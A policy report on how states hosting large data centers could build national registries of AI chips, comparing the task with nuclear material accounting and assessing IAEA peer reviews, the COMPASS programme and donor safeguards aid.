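# Building national accounting for AI chips in states that host large data centers but lack strong regulators

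## What a national registry of AI chips must do

A compute registry is a government record of how many advanced AI chips are in a country, where they are, who owns and operates them, and every change to these details. An advanced AI chip here means a data-center processor powerful enough to fall under US export controls on advanced computing. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, such as the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell series. The host state is the country where a data center is located. The exporter state is the country whose law controls the sale of the chips, currently mainly the United States.

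Much of the interest in registries comes from a gap in US export controls. The rules, in force since October 2022 and tightened several times, govern the sale of a chip but don't establish where it is a year later. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for authorizing chips over mobile networks, lists some of the court cases that followed. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had taken a similar route under false end-user paperwork. Investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. A registry in Malaysia might not have stopped such shipments, but it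 could have given an official there a reason to ask why servers consigned to a Malaysian buyer had never reached a Malaysian data center.

### The host states

The Gulf and Southeast Asia matter most. The Baker Institute (2026) counts all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman, Kuwait and Bahrain) as major players in AI, which overstates the role of the smaller ones. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have national AI companies, G42 and Humain, with US authorization to buy Blackwell chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that this authorization is conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In Southeast Asia, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of diversion,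 meaning the movement of goods to a user or use that the rules forbid. Singapore is included because it is a trading hub; few would call its administration weak. Concern about Thailand is more recent. According to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, US authorities in May 2026 publicly flagged a Bangkok firm with ties to the national AI programme for allegedly helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers.

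A national registry must count chips, because megawatts of power are not an adequate substitute. Governments and developers usually give data-center capacity in megawatts, often for campuses that exist mainly as plans, which makes it hard to say how many chips these states hold. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a joint campus in Abu Dhabi and put its capacity at 5 gigawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100). At that rate, the full campus would hold about five million H100-equivalents, and a one percent error in the conversion would amount to 50,000.

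Outside observers can often work out who bought AI chips, but much less often where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total, or about three million. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would locate more. A host state is better placed to find out where the chips are, provided it has the power to ask for that information.

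### The minimum record

Published designs for chip registries have much in common. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits Fist and Grunewald with an early version from 2023 that would require holders to report possession, transfer and decommissioning. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the registry tracks each chip from fabrication to data center to destruction, and producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds ownership history and declared end use.

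*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development, has the most exact text for a registry. Few host states would sign the treaty now, but a ministry could copy its record-keeping article almost unchanged. The article gives each party 120 days to report the location, type, quantity, serial numbers (where available) and interconnections of its chips. Each party must then update the report at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. Broken or surplus chips count as working chips until someone certifies their destruction.

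Most of these authors have an international body or the US government in mind as the keeper of the record. For a national registry, eight fields are the least that will do:

| Field | What goes in | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The maker's unique identifier | Nobody can tell one chip from another, or notice a swap |
| Model | A100, H100 and so on | Totals mix weak chips with strong ones |
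| Owner | The legal person with title to the chip | Resales pass unseen |
| Operator | The company that runs the data center | The state has nobody to ask for hardware records |
| Site | Address and hall, ideally the rack | Inspectors cannot find the chip |
| Date of arrival | Day of entry, with the import reference | Nobody can work out the stock on a given date |
| Transfer | Date, with old and new owner, operator or site | The chip stays on the books of a firm that sold it |
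| Scrapping | Date and proof of destruction | A "dead" chip can leave by the back door and go on working |

The transfer entry is the easiest to abuse. A firm that has smuggled its chips abroad could report that it sold them to a domestic buyer. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal for a non-profit register, deals with this by requiring the buyer to confirm each transfer before the entry changes.

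A registry also needs an initial count of the chips that entered the country before registration began. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a "census" based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. It also favors a low registration threshold, because a registry costs little to run and makes it easier to extend oversight later. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. A threshold this low is useful because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A state therefore depends mostly on records to track sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips. An agency with few staff can reasonably start with the large sites, but if the law covers only those, smugglers can avoid registration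 by keeping each site small.

The exporting state may soon keep its own record of the chips it sells abroad. Avellar and Grunewald want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, to hold a central registry of serial numbers and owners, though they concede that covering re-exports would require cooperation that foreign governments may not give. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would allow the US Commerce Department to record the location and current end-user of each exported chip, and to demand the information it needs from designers, sellers, distributors and others who handle the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed the underlying bill, the Chip Security Act, as one of three candidates for the annual defense bill. On 4 December, Faisal's *US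 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three chip-export bills. If the record-keeping clause becomes law, a host state will have a US record to reconcile with its own, which would help an honestly run registry but could also expose careless record-keeping.

### Who keeps the books in the nuclear system

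*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, the three-level system states use to show that their uranium and plutonium remain in peaceful use.

The operator of a reactor or fuel plant records the nuclear material it receives, ships, uses up or loses, and what it finds when it takes inventory. The state system of accounting and control (SSAC) is the country's arrangements for recording, controlling and reporting its nuclear material. One example the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives of such an arrangement is a system for measuring the quantities that a site receives, produces, ships, loses or removes from its inventory. A national agency, the safeguards authority, runs the SSAC. It checks the operators' records, combines them and sends reports to the IAEA in Vienna, whose inspectors compare the reports with the operators'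 records and with what they count and measure on site. Mutluer's *Working together to meet safeguards obligations* explains that non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement, which obliges each of them to maintain an SSAC.

The arrangement works because the levels check one another. When material moves between two plants, the sender and the receiver both report it, so a false entry by one will not match the other's report.

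For chips, the bottom level largely exists already, because data-center operators need asset inventories to run their business. The top level has no equivalent. The closest is the end-use check, in which officials from the exporting state visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared. Avellar and Grunewald describe the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs such checks, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. A new chip agency in a host state would therefore fill the middle level without a reliable inspector above it, whereas foreign inspectors recheck the counts of a small nuclear authority.

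*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about borrowing from the IAEA. The agency is credible because its inspectors can physically verify what states report, by counting centrifuges, measuring isotopic ratios and detecting traces of fissile material. An AI agency built on the same design could lack that ability. This objection is strong against plans to inspect AI models but much weaker against a hardware registry, because inspectors can count chips. They could not use the IAEA's forensic methods to detect past diversion, however, because chips leave no isotopic traces in a rack after they are removed.

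### Where chips are easier, and where they are harder

AI chips can be counted exactly because they come in whole units with serial numbers. If everyone is honest, the registry will match the stock, and if chips are missing, it will show which ones. Nuclear material is harder to account for because much of it is powder, liquid or gas, which plants have to weigh and sample. Every measurement has an error, so a large plant's records will differ somewhat from its stock even when everyone is honest.

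That advantage holds only if the serial number belongs to the chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. US prosecutors alleged that the conspirators shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment runs. As a stronger test than reading a label, they suggest cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a key embedded in the hardware.

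Anyone who wants to use uranium must physically have it, but a customer in a restricted country can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The chip never leaves its rack, so the registry would show no discrepancy. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate such cloud access, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Detecting it requires records of how chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for checking how much computing took place and whether the declared uses add up to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "chip use registries", in which data-center operators log their workloads, and warns that an adversary could split one large job so that it looks like several. Both methods are much more intrusive than a list of hardware, but they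 also require one, since nobody can judge whether declared use accounts for all the computing in a building without knowing how many chips it holds.

Chips also lose their value quickly, whereas a stock of plutonium-239 from the 1960s still needs guarding because its half-life is about 24,000 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes impressive growth in the computing and memory performance of successive Nvidia chips, so a model that is worth smuggling today will be second-rate in a few years. A small agency can therefore eventually drop old models from the register. But if an annual report arrives six months late, a large part of a chip's useful life has already passed, which is an argument for something like the 90-day updates in the draft treaty.

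### One year's balance

The central sum of nuclear accounting is the material balance. It carries over to chips unchanged:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − losses

If a country starts the year with 10,000 chips, imports 6,000, exports 500 and scraps 200, it should end with 10,000 + 6,000 − 500 − 200 = 15,300. If inspectors count only 15,150 chips, the difference of 150, just under one percent, needs explaining.

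Nuclear accountants call such a gap "material unaccounted for", and it is no proof of theft. Someone may have scrapped a batch and not yet filed the form. Failed chips are another candidate: an operator sends one back to the maker, books the replacement as an arrival and forgets to book the departure. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. On 15,300 chips that makes roughly 69. So even if every operator had forgotten every failed chip, some 80 would still be missing. (The rate itself is rough, as it works out at about five replacements a year in the center's whole fleet.)

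The model of the missing chips matters as well as their number. US export rules measure a chip's power by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies its operations per second by the bit length of each operation. TPP is about 5,000 for an A100 and 15,800 for an H100. If the 150 missing chips are H100s, the country has lost track of the computing power of about 475 A100s.

Checking serial numbers can reveal missing chips that a comparison of totals would hide. Suppose the register lists 15,300 chips and inspectors count 15,150, but 100 of the chips they count are not in the register. They have then found only 15,050 registered chips, so 250 are missing, whereas comparing totals would show a shortfall of only 150. Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every serial number. If 150 of the 15,300 registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers from the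 register has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, but determining how many are missing requires a full count.

Now suppose the state licenses exports but does not register imports. Malaysia's permit rule for advanced AI chips, for example, covers exports, transhipments and transits, according to TechNode Global. Such a state knows that 500 chips left with a permit, but not that 6,000 came in. It also does not know the opening stock of 10,000, because that figure is the arrivals of earlier years minus the chips that have gone since. The state therefore has no expected total to compare with its count of 15,150, and cannot tell that 150 chips are missing. Export permits cannot reveal them, because smugglers do not apply for permits.

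The state therefore lacks a record of chips arriving and has no ready substitute for one. Customs declarations generally list servers under broad tariff headings, without the serial numbers of the chips inside. US export filings come closer, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, they show cumulative shipments and not what is on site today. The state needs a one-off census to set the opening figure and a rule requiring importers to report serial numbers from then on.

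### Four ways for a regulator to be weak

An agency may be unable to keep such a balance because it lacks legal power, data, skilled staff, or standing against large operators. Each of these problems needs a largely different remedy.

Legal power means being able to demand a declaration, enter a building, read the labels and punish a false return. Without it, a ministry can only ask for information. Even the United States has gaps in this power. Avellar and Grunewald note that its general record-keeping rules for exports do not cover inventory logs; only companies with a special status, Data Center Validated End Users, must keep logs and report twice a year. A host state can close this gap with one statute if its legislature is willing to pass it.

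Even an agency with full legal powers may not know which firms to ask about their chips. Some buyers get chips directly from Nvidia or a server maker, but others go through distributors, who sell to many small resellers around the world. Large data center campuses are easy to find, but to find a firm that bought 200 chips from a reseller two years ago, the agency will need customs files, records of electricity connections and makers' sales records.

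The registry also needs staff who can reconcile a list of 15,000 serial numbers against an operator's database and spot which mismatches are typing errors, and others who can inspect a rack and tell a working server from a prop. These skills come from auditing and data-center operations, and people who have them can usually earn more at the companies they would be inspecting.

Of the things a weak regulator lacks, standing with the companies it oversees is the hardest for outsiders to provide. COMPASS, the IAEA's assistance programme for nuclear authorities, assesses a country under six headings, which include law, accounting, information systems and staffing but not the authority's standing with the firms it regulates. A regulator in a chip-hosting state may have little. 9DASHLINE's *Malaysia's gamble* observes that most of Malaysia's involvement in AI development is foreign investment in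 data centers, with money from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An official there who wants to pursue 150 missing chips may have to accuse a company that the government spent years trying to attract. In Saudi Arabia the company could be Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up.

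## IAEA peer reviews and the COMPASS programme

Many nuclear authorities have lacked the legal power, data and skilled staff that a chip registry would also need, and the IAEA has sent teams to advise them since 2004. Its Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) runs peer reviews in which outside experts visit a state at its request, assess how it accounts for nuclear material and recommend changes. The Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS) helps selected states make such changes through legal advice, training, equipment and software. SRA is the IAEA's term for a safeguards authority.

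An ISSAS team reviews a country's system of accounting for nuclear material and does not audit the material itself. A similar team for AI chips would probably not discover that 150 chips were missing, but it could tell the national agency whether the agency's records and powers would allow it to detect such a loss.

### A mission from request to follow-up

In its current guidelines, the IAEA (2021) offers ISSAS missions to any state with a safeguards agreement, even one with no significant nuclear activity. The government must request a mission, ideally a year ahead, and the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve it. The IAEA then appoints a coordinator and a team leader, who normally spend two or three days in the country six to nine months before the mission. They settle the scope, dates and sites with the national authority and agree which information must stay confidential.

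Next, the state assesses itself. For each area under review, officials write three or four pages on how their system meets the IAEA's conditions. They list the gaps and what they are doing about each, including any money or staff committed. The review team needs this at least two months before it arrives, together with the relevant laws and procedures. Officials at a new chip agency might learn more from this exercise than from the visit, because they would have to find out which law, if any, lets them enter a data hall.

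The team usually has four to seven members, a mix of IAEA staff and outside experts who know how other countries run their systems. One member is typically an IAEA inspector from a section that does not cover the host country. The host agrees to the final list of members.

The visit takes three to seven working days. Team members read documents, interview officials and plant staff, and watch accounting work at sites the state has selected. Some of their sample questions would suit a chip agency, such as whether the authority can enter any nuclear facility at any time and whether its budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry. They also ask whether the authority is independent of the bodies that promote nuclear energy or run the plants. A ministry that kept the chip registry while trying to attract data-center investors would struggle to show such independence.

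Before leaving, the team presents its preliminary findings to the authority. A draft report follows within about a month. The state then has a month to correct factual errors, but it cannot have the recommendations rewritten. The final version is due within three months of the mission. It separates recommendations, which must be based on the state's safeguards agreements or the IAEA's main guidance, from suggestions, which can draw on the team's experience. It also records good practices that other states might copy.

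The report includes an action plan with due dates, and the IAEA's safeguards training section tracks progress. The state can request a follow-up mission, typically two to four years after the first. According to the guidelines, a follow-up after more than four years may do less good.

The duty to maintain an SSAC is binding, but the rest of this is voluntary. A state decides whether to invite a mission and has a say in its scope, and the mission's recommendations are advisory.

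The report is also private unless the host chooses otherwise. The IAEA initially gives it only to the authorities concerned, the contributors and relevant IAEA staff. This probably makes self-assessments franker, since officials can admit gaps without the press reporting them, but it also means that outsiders seldom learn what a mission found. For chips, that would be a serious drawback, because the US officials who approve exports are among the people a host state most needs to convince.

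### What the 2021 revision changed

The self-assessment is the most important addition since the IAEA's *ISSAS guidelines* (2005). Under the old procedure, the state sent its laws, organization charts and procedures, and the team identified the gaps itself. In 2022, Bangladesh hosted the first mission to use the new method, according to the IAEA's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting*.

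Before the revision, teams compared national systems with guidelines from 1980, which predate the additional protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. They now use guidance from 2016 onwards, including a model regulation that a state can adapt. The revision also increased team size to four to seven members, from two to six, and added a follow-up mission.

In 2005, the stated purposes of the interviews included examining the relationship between the authority and the plant operator. The 2021 list omits this purpose, which may be a loss, although several sample questions still cover the authority's independence. If a chip regulator oversees a hyperscaler or a state-backed AI company, its relationship with that company deserves its own interview.

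ISSAS has always been a small service. The IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries between 2004 and October 2021, or about 1.4 a year. In December 2023, the IAEA counted 182 states required to maintain an SSAC. At 1.4 missions a year, visiting each once would take about 130 years. Many of these states have little or no nuclear material and may never need a visit, but a review service for chip accounting of the same size would also have to choose carefully which states to visit.

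### From advice to assistance

An authority can learn from a mission report that it needs new inspection procedures, but someone still has to write them. The IAEA launched COMPASS in September 2020 to combine several kinds of practical help in one programme. The seven states in the pilot, which ended in March 2023, were Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uzbekistan.

Each pilot state assessed its needs with the IAEA and agreed on a workplan that set out the activities, their timing and the expected outcomes. Partner states then supplied much of the expertise. The Czech Republic, for example, gave four webinars, hosted three technical visits and sent an expert to one pilot state.

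To provide legal help, IAEA lawyers first review the nuclear law and regulations with national officials. Aparo, Derrough and colleagues (2022), in *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)*, describe how experts from partner states then help draft more detailed accounting procedures and guidelines. A chip agency would need equivalent documents, including a form for reporting a failed chip and a rule for what an inspector does when a serial number is missing.

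Training ranges from webinars to practice at real plants. In November 2022, participants in a seminar for the pilot states visited Zwentendorf, an Austrian nuclear power plant that never operated and is now used for training. Bangladesh's programme later included a mock inspection at its Rooppur plant. Chip inspectors could train the same way in a working data hall, with a few relabeled or dummy servers among the real ones.

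The package can also include safeguards instruments, computers and software (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2021, *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)*). Separately, the IAEA runs an encrypted web portal through which states submit their declarations. The portal also logs all correspondence (Yamada, *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*). A similar shared portal for chips would spare each host state the cost of building its own, though some governments would hesitate to store the locations of their data centers on a foreign server.

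### What the pilot states gained

The IAEA and its partners carried out 96 activities in the pilot, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS*, an average of just under 14 per state. Six of the seven states received training on the legal basis of safeguards and help reviewing their laws and regulations. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* credits the pilot with "new laws, regulations and/or procedures across the seven States". Because of the "and/or", a state that issued one office procedure would count alongside one that passed a nuclear law.

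Little public information is available on individual states. Turkey was building its first nuclear power plant, and Hatem Karakurt of its regulator said that plant staff needed training in accounting while the regulator's staff needed training in control. *The IAEA noted successful cooperation with Uzbekistan* (2023), published by the Uzbek state news agency Dunyo, describes the country as one of the first to complete its pilot activities but gives no figures. The IAEA's summary of the pilot includes no separate results for Guatemala, Jordan or Rwanda.

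Malaysia has given one of the fuller accounts of COMPASS. Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an assistant director at the Department of Atomic Energy, Malaysia's safeguards authority, called the programme a "game changer" and said it had helped the department find gaps in how the country applied safeguards. Over two years, the department also reviewed its regulations, developed technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improved staff training.

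Licence conditions are practical for a small agency because it can use them to require an operator to keep detailed records without returning to parliament each time. They work only if the operator needs a licence. Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips does not cover imports, so a data center that imports chips and keeps them has no chip permit to which officials could attach conditions. Officials would have to attach them to another approval, such as one for investment incentives or a power connection, or obtain a new law.

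Saudi Arabia's safeguards authority is the Nuclear and Radiological Regulatory Commission, which answers directly to the prime minister. Arab News' *IAEA recognizes Saudi Arabia’s role in Compass nuclear initiative* (2023) reports that the kingdom was among the first six states to join COMPASS and that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave the commission's representative a certificate of appreciation in June 2023. The article does not mention any law or procedure that resulted, or how many staff were trained.

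An earlier, separate IAEA mission assessed Saudi Arabia's preparations for nuclear power in July 2018. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Saudi Arabia's nuclear infrastructure* noted that the government could decide for itself whether to follow the mission's recommendations.

Throughout the pilot, Saudi Arabia also had a small quantities protocol, which reduces safeguards duties for states with little or no nuclear material. Its protocol used the original 1970s text. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that this text suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out verification there. The IAEA was therefore helping Saudi Arabia build an accounting system that IAEA inspectors had no right to check. The IAEA's board had judged the original text a weakness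 in 2005, but Saudi Arabia kept its protocol until the second half of 2024.

Similarly, a government may welcome training and software for its chip registry long before it lets foreigners check the entries against the chips in its data centers. Donors who want to provide help and verify the registry would do well to negotiate access at the start, while they still have aid to offer.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have since become donors to COMPASS. Evidently, a lack of money had not held the Saudi authority back. The ISSAS rules allow a host state to pay for its own mission, and a Gulf state could also pay for a review of its chip registry.

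### The first regular cycle

After the pilot, the IAEA invited all states to apply for COMPASS and chose Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, whose cycle began in January 2024. Each programme now starts with an ISSAS mission, unless the state has had one recently. Cameroon and Ghana hosted theirs in mid-2024 and Bolivia in March 2025, while Bangladesh relied on its 2022 mission. The resulting workplans include performance indicators. The IAEA also matches each state with up to three partner countries.

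The start was slow. The IAEA counted 16 activities in 2024, but eight were kick-off events and bilateral meetings. Bangladesh received five of the other eight: a review of its regulations, a training course, the mock inspection, a webinar and a preparatory meeting. Ghana received the remaining three, a legal briefing and two online sessions on writing procedures. Bolivia and Cameroon were still at the planning stage at the end of the year, apart from Cameroon's ISSAS mission.

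The pace picked up a little between July 2024 and June 2025, when the IAEA delivered 20 activities, including two reviews of regulations and two national training courses. Even so, a programme that took a year to go from selection to substantial help would be slow for AI chips, because the host might have installed a new generation of hardware by then.

In November 2026, Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, listed the completion of the first regular cycle among the department's achievements since 2022. Xinhua's report of the speech, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), gives no results for the four states. The IAEA had planned a final report on the cycle and a longer-term study of whether the gains last. That study will be more useful than another count of workshops, particularly if it records whether the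 people COMPASS trained still work for their authorities.

COMPASS is now part of the IAEA's regular offering but still runs mainly on voluntary contributions. Nine states had given money to the 2024–2026 cycle by the end of its first year: Australia, Belgium, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other countries contributed experts and training. The IAEA says the programme's future depends on further contributions. A chip agency that relied on such a programme to maintain its database could lose that support when a donor's priorities changed.

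### How far to trust the results

Most of the public information about COMPASS comes from the IAEA or from officials who received its help. The 2021 and 2022 conference papers have five co-authors, all of whom worked for the IAEA. There is no reason to doubt that the training took place or that Malaysian officials found it useful. But showing that COMPASS worked requires evidence that the authorities now keep better accounts and would not have improved without the programme.

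States tend to join COMPASS when they are already changing. The IAEA notes that the need for a strong SSAC is most evident when a country is planning a nuclear facility or taking on new reporting duties. Such a country would probably write regulations and train staff even without COMPASS.

It is hard to tell whether COMPASS helped end Saudi Arabia's small quantities protocol. Two states gave up these protocols in 2024, Saudi Arabia and Bolivia, and both were COMPASS participants. COMPASS can hardly have caused Bolivia's change, because Bolivia's protocol had ended by June 2024, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024), at least eight months before its ISSAS mission. The programme may have helped persuade Saudi Arabia, but the kingdom's own plans for nuclear power may also have contributed.

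Comparing the findings of ISSAS missions before and after the assistance would be a fairer test of COMPASS. Turkey hosted a mission in the year to June 2024, after its pilot programme had ended, so the IAEA and the Turkish government probably have a good idea of what still needed fixing after COMPASS. The mission's report is restricted, so its findings are not public.

The IAEA also has better measures than the number of activities, because it receives every state's accounting reports and knows how late they are and how many errors they contain. Neither its summary of the pilot nor its progress brief gives those figures for the participating states. Similar aid has had trouble with monitoring too. World Nuclear News' *EC needs strategy in efforts to improve global nuclear safety, say auditors* reports that the European Court of Auditors found shortcomings in how the European Commission followed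 up its nuclear safety projects abroad.

A chip programme could avoid this problem with little effort by recording a few figures before it begins. Useful figures would be the share of chips inspectors can find from a random sample of serial numbers, the average delay in reporting a transfer, and the time officials take to explain a discrepancy. If the programme had more applicants than places, the states on the waiting list could provide a rough comparison.

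### What a chip programme could copy

Most of the ISSAS method would transfer with little change. Its six review areas at national level apply to any system that accounts for sensitive goods, and many of the specimen questions need only new nouns:

| Review area | Question for a nuclear authority | Question for a chip agency |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Can it enter any nuclear facility at any time? | Can it enter any data hall and read serial numbers? |
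| Accounting and reporting | What happens when the sender's and receiver's figures differ? | What happens when the seller and buyer report different chips? |
| Exports and imports | How does it work with the export-control body? | Does customs pass on the details of every server that arrives? |
| Information system | Does it record the type, amount and location of all material? | Does it record the model, serial number and site of every chip? |
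| Inspections | Does it inspect plants itself or only check the operator's own inspections? | Do officials count chips or only audit the operator's count? |
| Staff and training | How does the state train people to account for material? | Who teaches inspectors to tell a working server from a replica? |

The self-assessment would be the easiest step to copy, since a government can do it without outside help. Workplans, partner matching and mock inspections would also be easy to copy. A model regulation would probably save the most time, because each host state would otherwise have to draft its own definitions of a chip, an owner and a transfer.

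The treaty duty behind these steps is much harder to replace. ISSAS teams measure a state against its safeguards agreement, but a chip team would have no agreed international standard. It could use the host's own law, but the review would then miss any gaps in that law. For example, reviewers who tested Malaysia only against its chip permit rule could find it fully compliant for issuing export permits and never ask about the missing record of arrivals.

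Inspections also give the IAEA's advice some force. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, according to Xinhua, so a government that ignores a recommendation on its nuclear accounts may later have to explain the same weakness to an inspector. It could usually ignore a recommendation on its chip accounts without having to explain itself later.

The United States could create a comparable duty by making a review of the registry a condition of chip sales. That would give the host a reason to act, but US officials would want to see the report, and a host that expected a bad result to delay its next shipment would have good reason to hide problems from the review team.

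A partial solution would be to publish each recommendation, its due date and whether the host has carried it out, while keeping findings about individual sites confidential. The ISSAS rules already let the host decide whether to distribute the report more widely, so a state that wanted to reassure its suppliers could start by using that discretion.

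## Donor programmes for nuclear safeguards

Several governments that fund COMPASS also run their own safeguards programmes. Some of these are decades older than COMPASS and should offer evidence of whether a safeguards authority keeps good accounts after the training ends, but the donors have kept much better records of the training than of its effects.

### What the donors provide

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear weapons and works against their spread, runs the International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP). The programme grew out of pairings between American laboratories and foreign research institutes. The first began in 1982, between Los Alamos and Mexico's National Institute of Nuclear Research, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's magazine, Science & Technology Review. Much of the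 laboratories' work concerned radiation protection, research reactors and waste. By 2018 the programme had more than 40 partner countries and organizations, according to NNSA's *International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program* (2018).

INSEP ties its help to the IAEA's Milestones, a staged guide for countries considering nuclear power (NNSA, 2017). A country that follows the guide should have its accounting system ready before its reactor. States that host AI chips are working in the opposite order, because their data centers are already running.

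Much of the help comes as short courses. In March 2017, ministry officials from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar attended a three-day workshop in Yangon to compare how they were carrying out their safeguards agreements. The US Department of Energy paid for it, and the IAEA and a US national laboratory supplied some of the content. VERTIC, a London organization that works on treaty verification, sent a researcher to explain the law, according to its *Katherine Tajer participates in the International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP)* (2017). Teaching three small states together makes sense when none of them has much to account for, and the same approach would suit the smaller Gulf states.

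The European Union has paid for nuclear assistance abroad since 1991, when it began helping the Soviet successor states with their reactors. It now does this through the European Instrument for International Nuclear Safety Cooperation (INSC). The European Commission's *Ex-ante evaluation of a new instrument combining the current European Instrument* (2025) gives the INSC's budget as €300 million for 2021–2027, down from €325 million for the previous seven years. Safeguards receive only part of this, because the fund also covers reactor safety and radioactive waste. The current safeguards partners are Iran, the candidates for EU membership, and African countries, which the EU reaches through the African Commission on Nuclear Energy.

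One EU contract trained 88 people in eight sessions of eleven. According to the European Commission, they included regulators, customs officers and plant operators. A chip programme should train the same mix, because the host states lack a record of arriving chips, and that record has to start with customs.

Japan contributes a permanent school, the Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security (ISCN). The Japan Atomic Energy Agency opened it in 2010, after a Japanese pledge at that year's nuclear security summit in Washington. The center teaches officials, many from other Asian countries, how to account for nuclear material and protect it. Because it is permanent, it can offer the same course every year, so an authority that loses its accountant can send the replacement for training.

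The British programme is much smaller and mostly helps the IAEA itself. The United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* reports contributions of over £5 million, in money and in kind, to more than 35 tasks in the three years to March 2024. Most of these tasks supported the IAEA's inspectors and analysts through laboratory analysis, satellite images and courses at British nuclear plants, but a few helped national authorities. Britain helped pay for online exercises on preparing reports for the IAEA, and its nuclear regulator advised a COMPASS pilot state on a national training plan. Britain also paid for an IAEA analyst to work with the regulator on the rules that accounting software for national authorities should follow.

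Britain also lends the IAEA "cost-free experts". The donor pays the salary and overheads, and the expert works in Vienna as an IAEA official, normally for an initial two years. One satellite-image analyst who started in January 2020 stayed for five years. A chip agency could use the same arrangement to borrow an auditor who has reconciled large hardware inventories, and two years should be long enough to train a successor.

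Like Britain, the United States gives a good deal of technology to the inspectors. NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2024) reports more than 82 technologies transferred to the IAEA since 2008, including software for a station that automatically weighs and measures uranium cylinders. For chips, a donor would have to give such tools to the national agency, which would then have to maintain them.

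### What the evaluations measured

The count of 88 people trained measures output, not outcomes such as whether their countries' reports now reach the IAEA on time and need fewer corrections, or whether most of the 88 are still in their posts five years later.

Consultants who reviewed the EU's programme in 2021 found that it had achieved its objectives for 2014–2020 and exceeded its targets in every area, but that projects often ended more than ten years after a country had asked for help. Both findings can be true if the targets mostly count activities. A second team, which reviewed all of the EU's funds for work abroad, concluded in 2024 that the system for tracking results still mainly measured outputs despite repeated efforts to change it. It also thought the programme was weak at agreeing on common objectives with partner countries.

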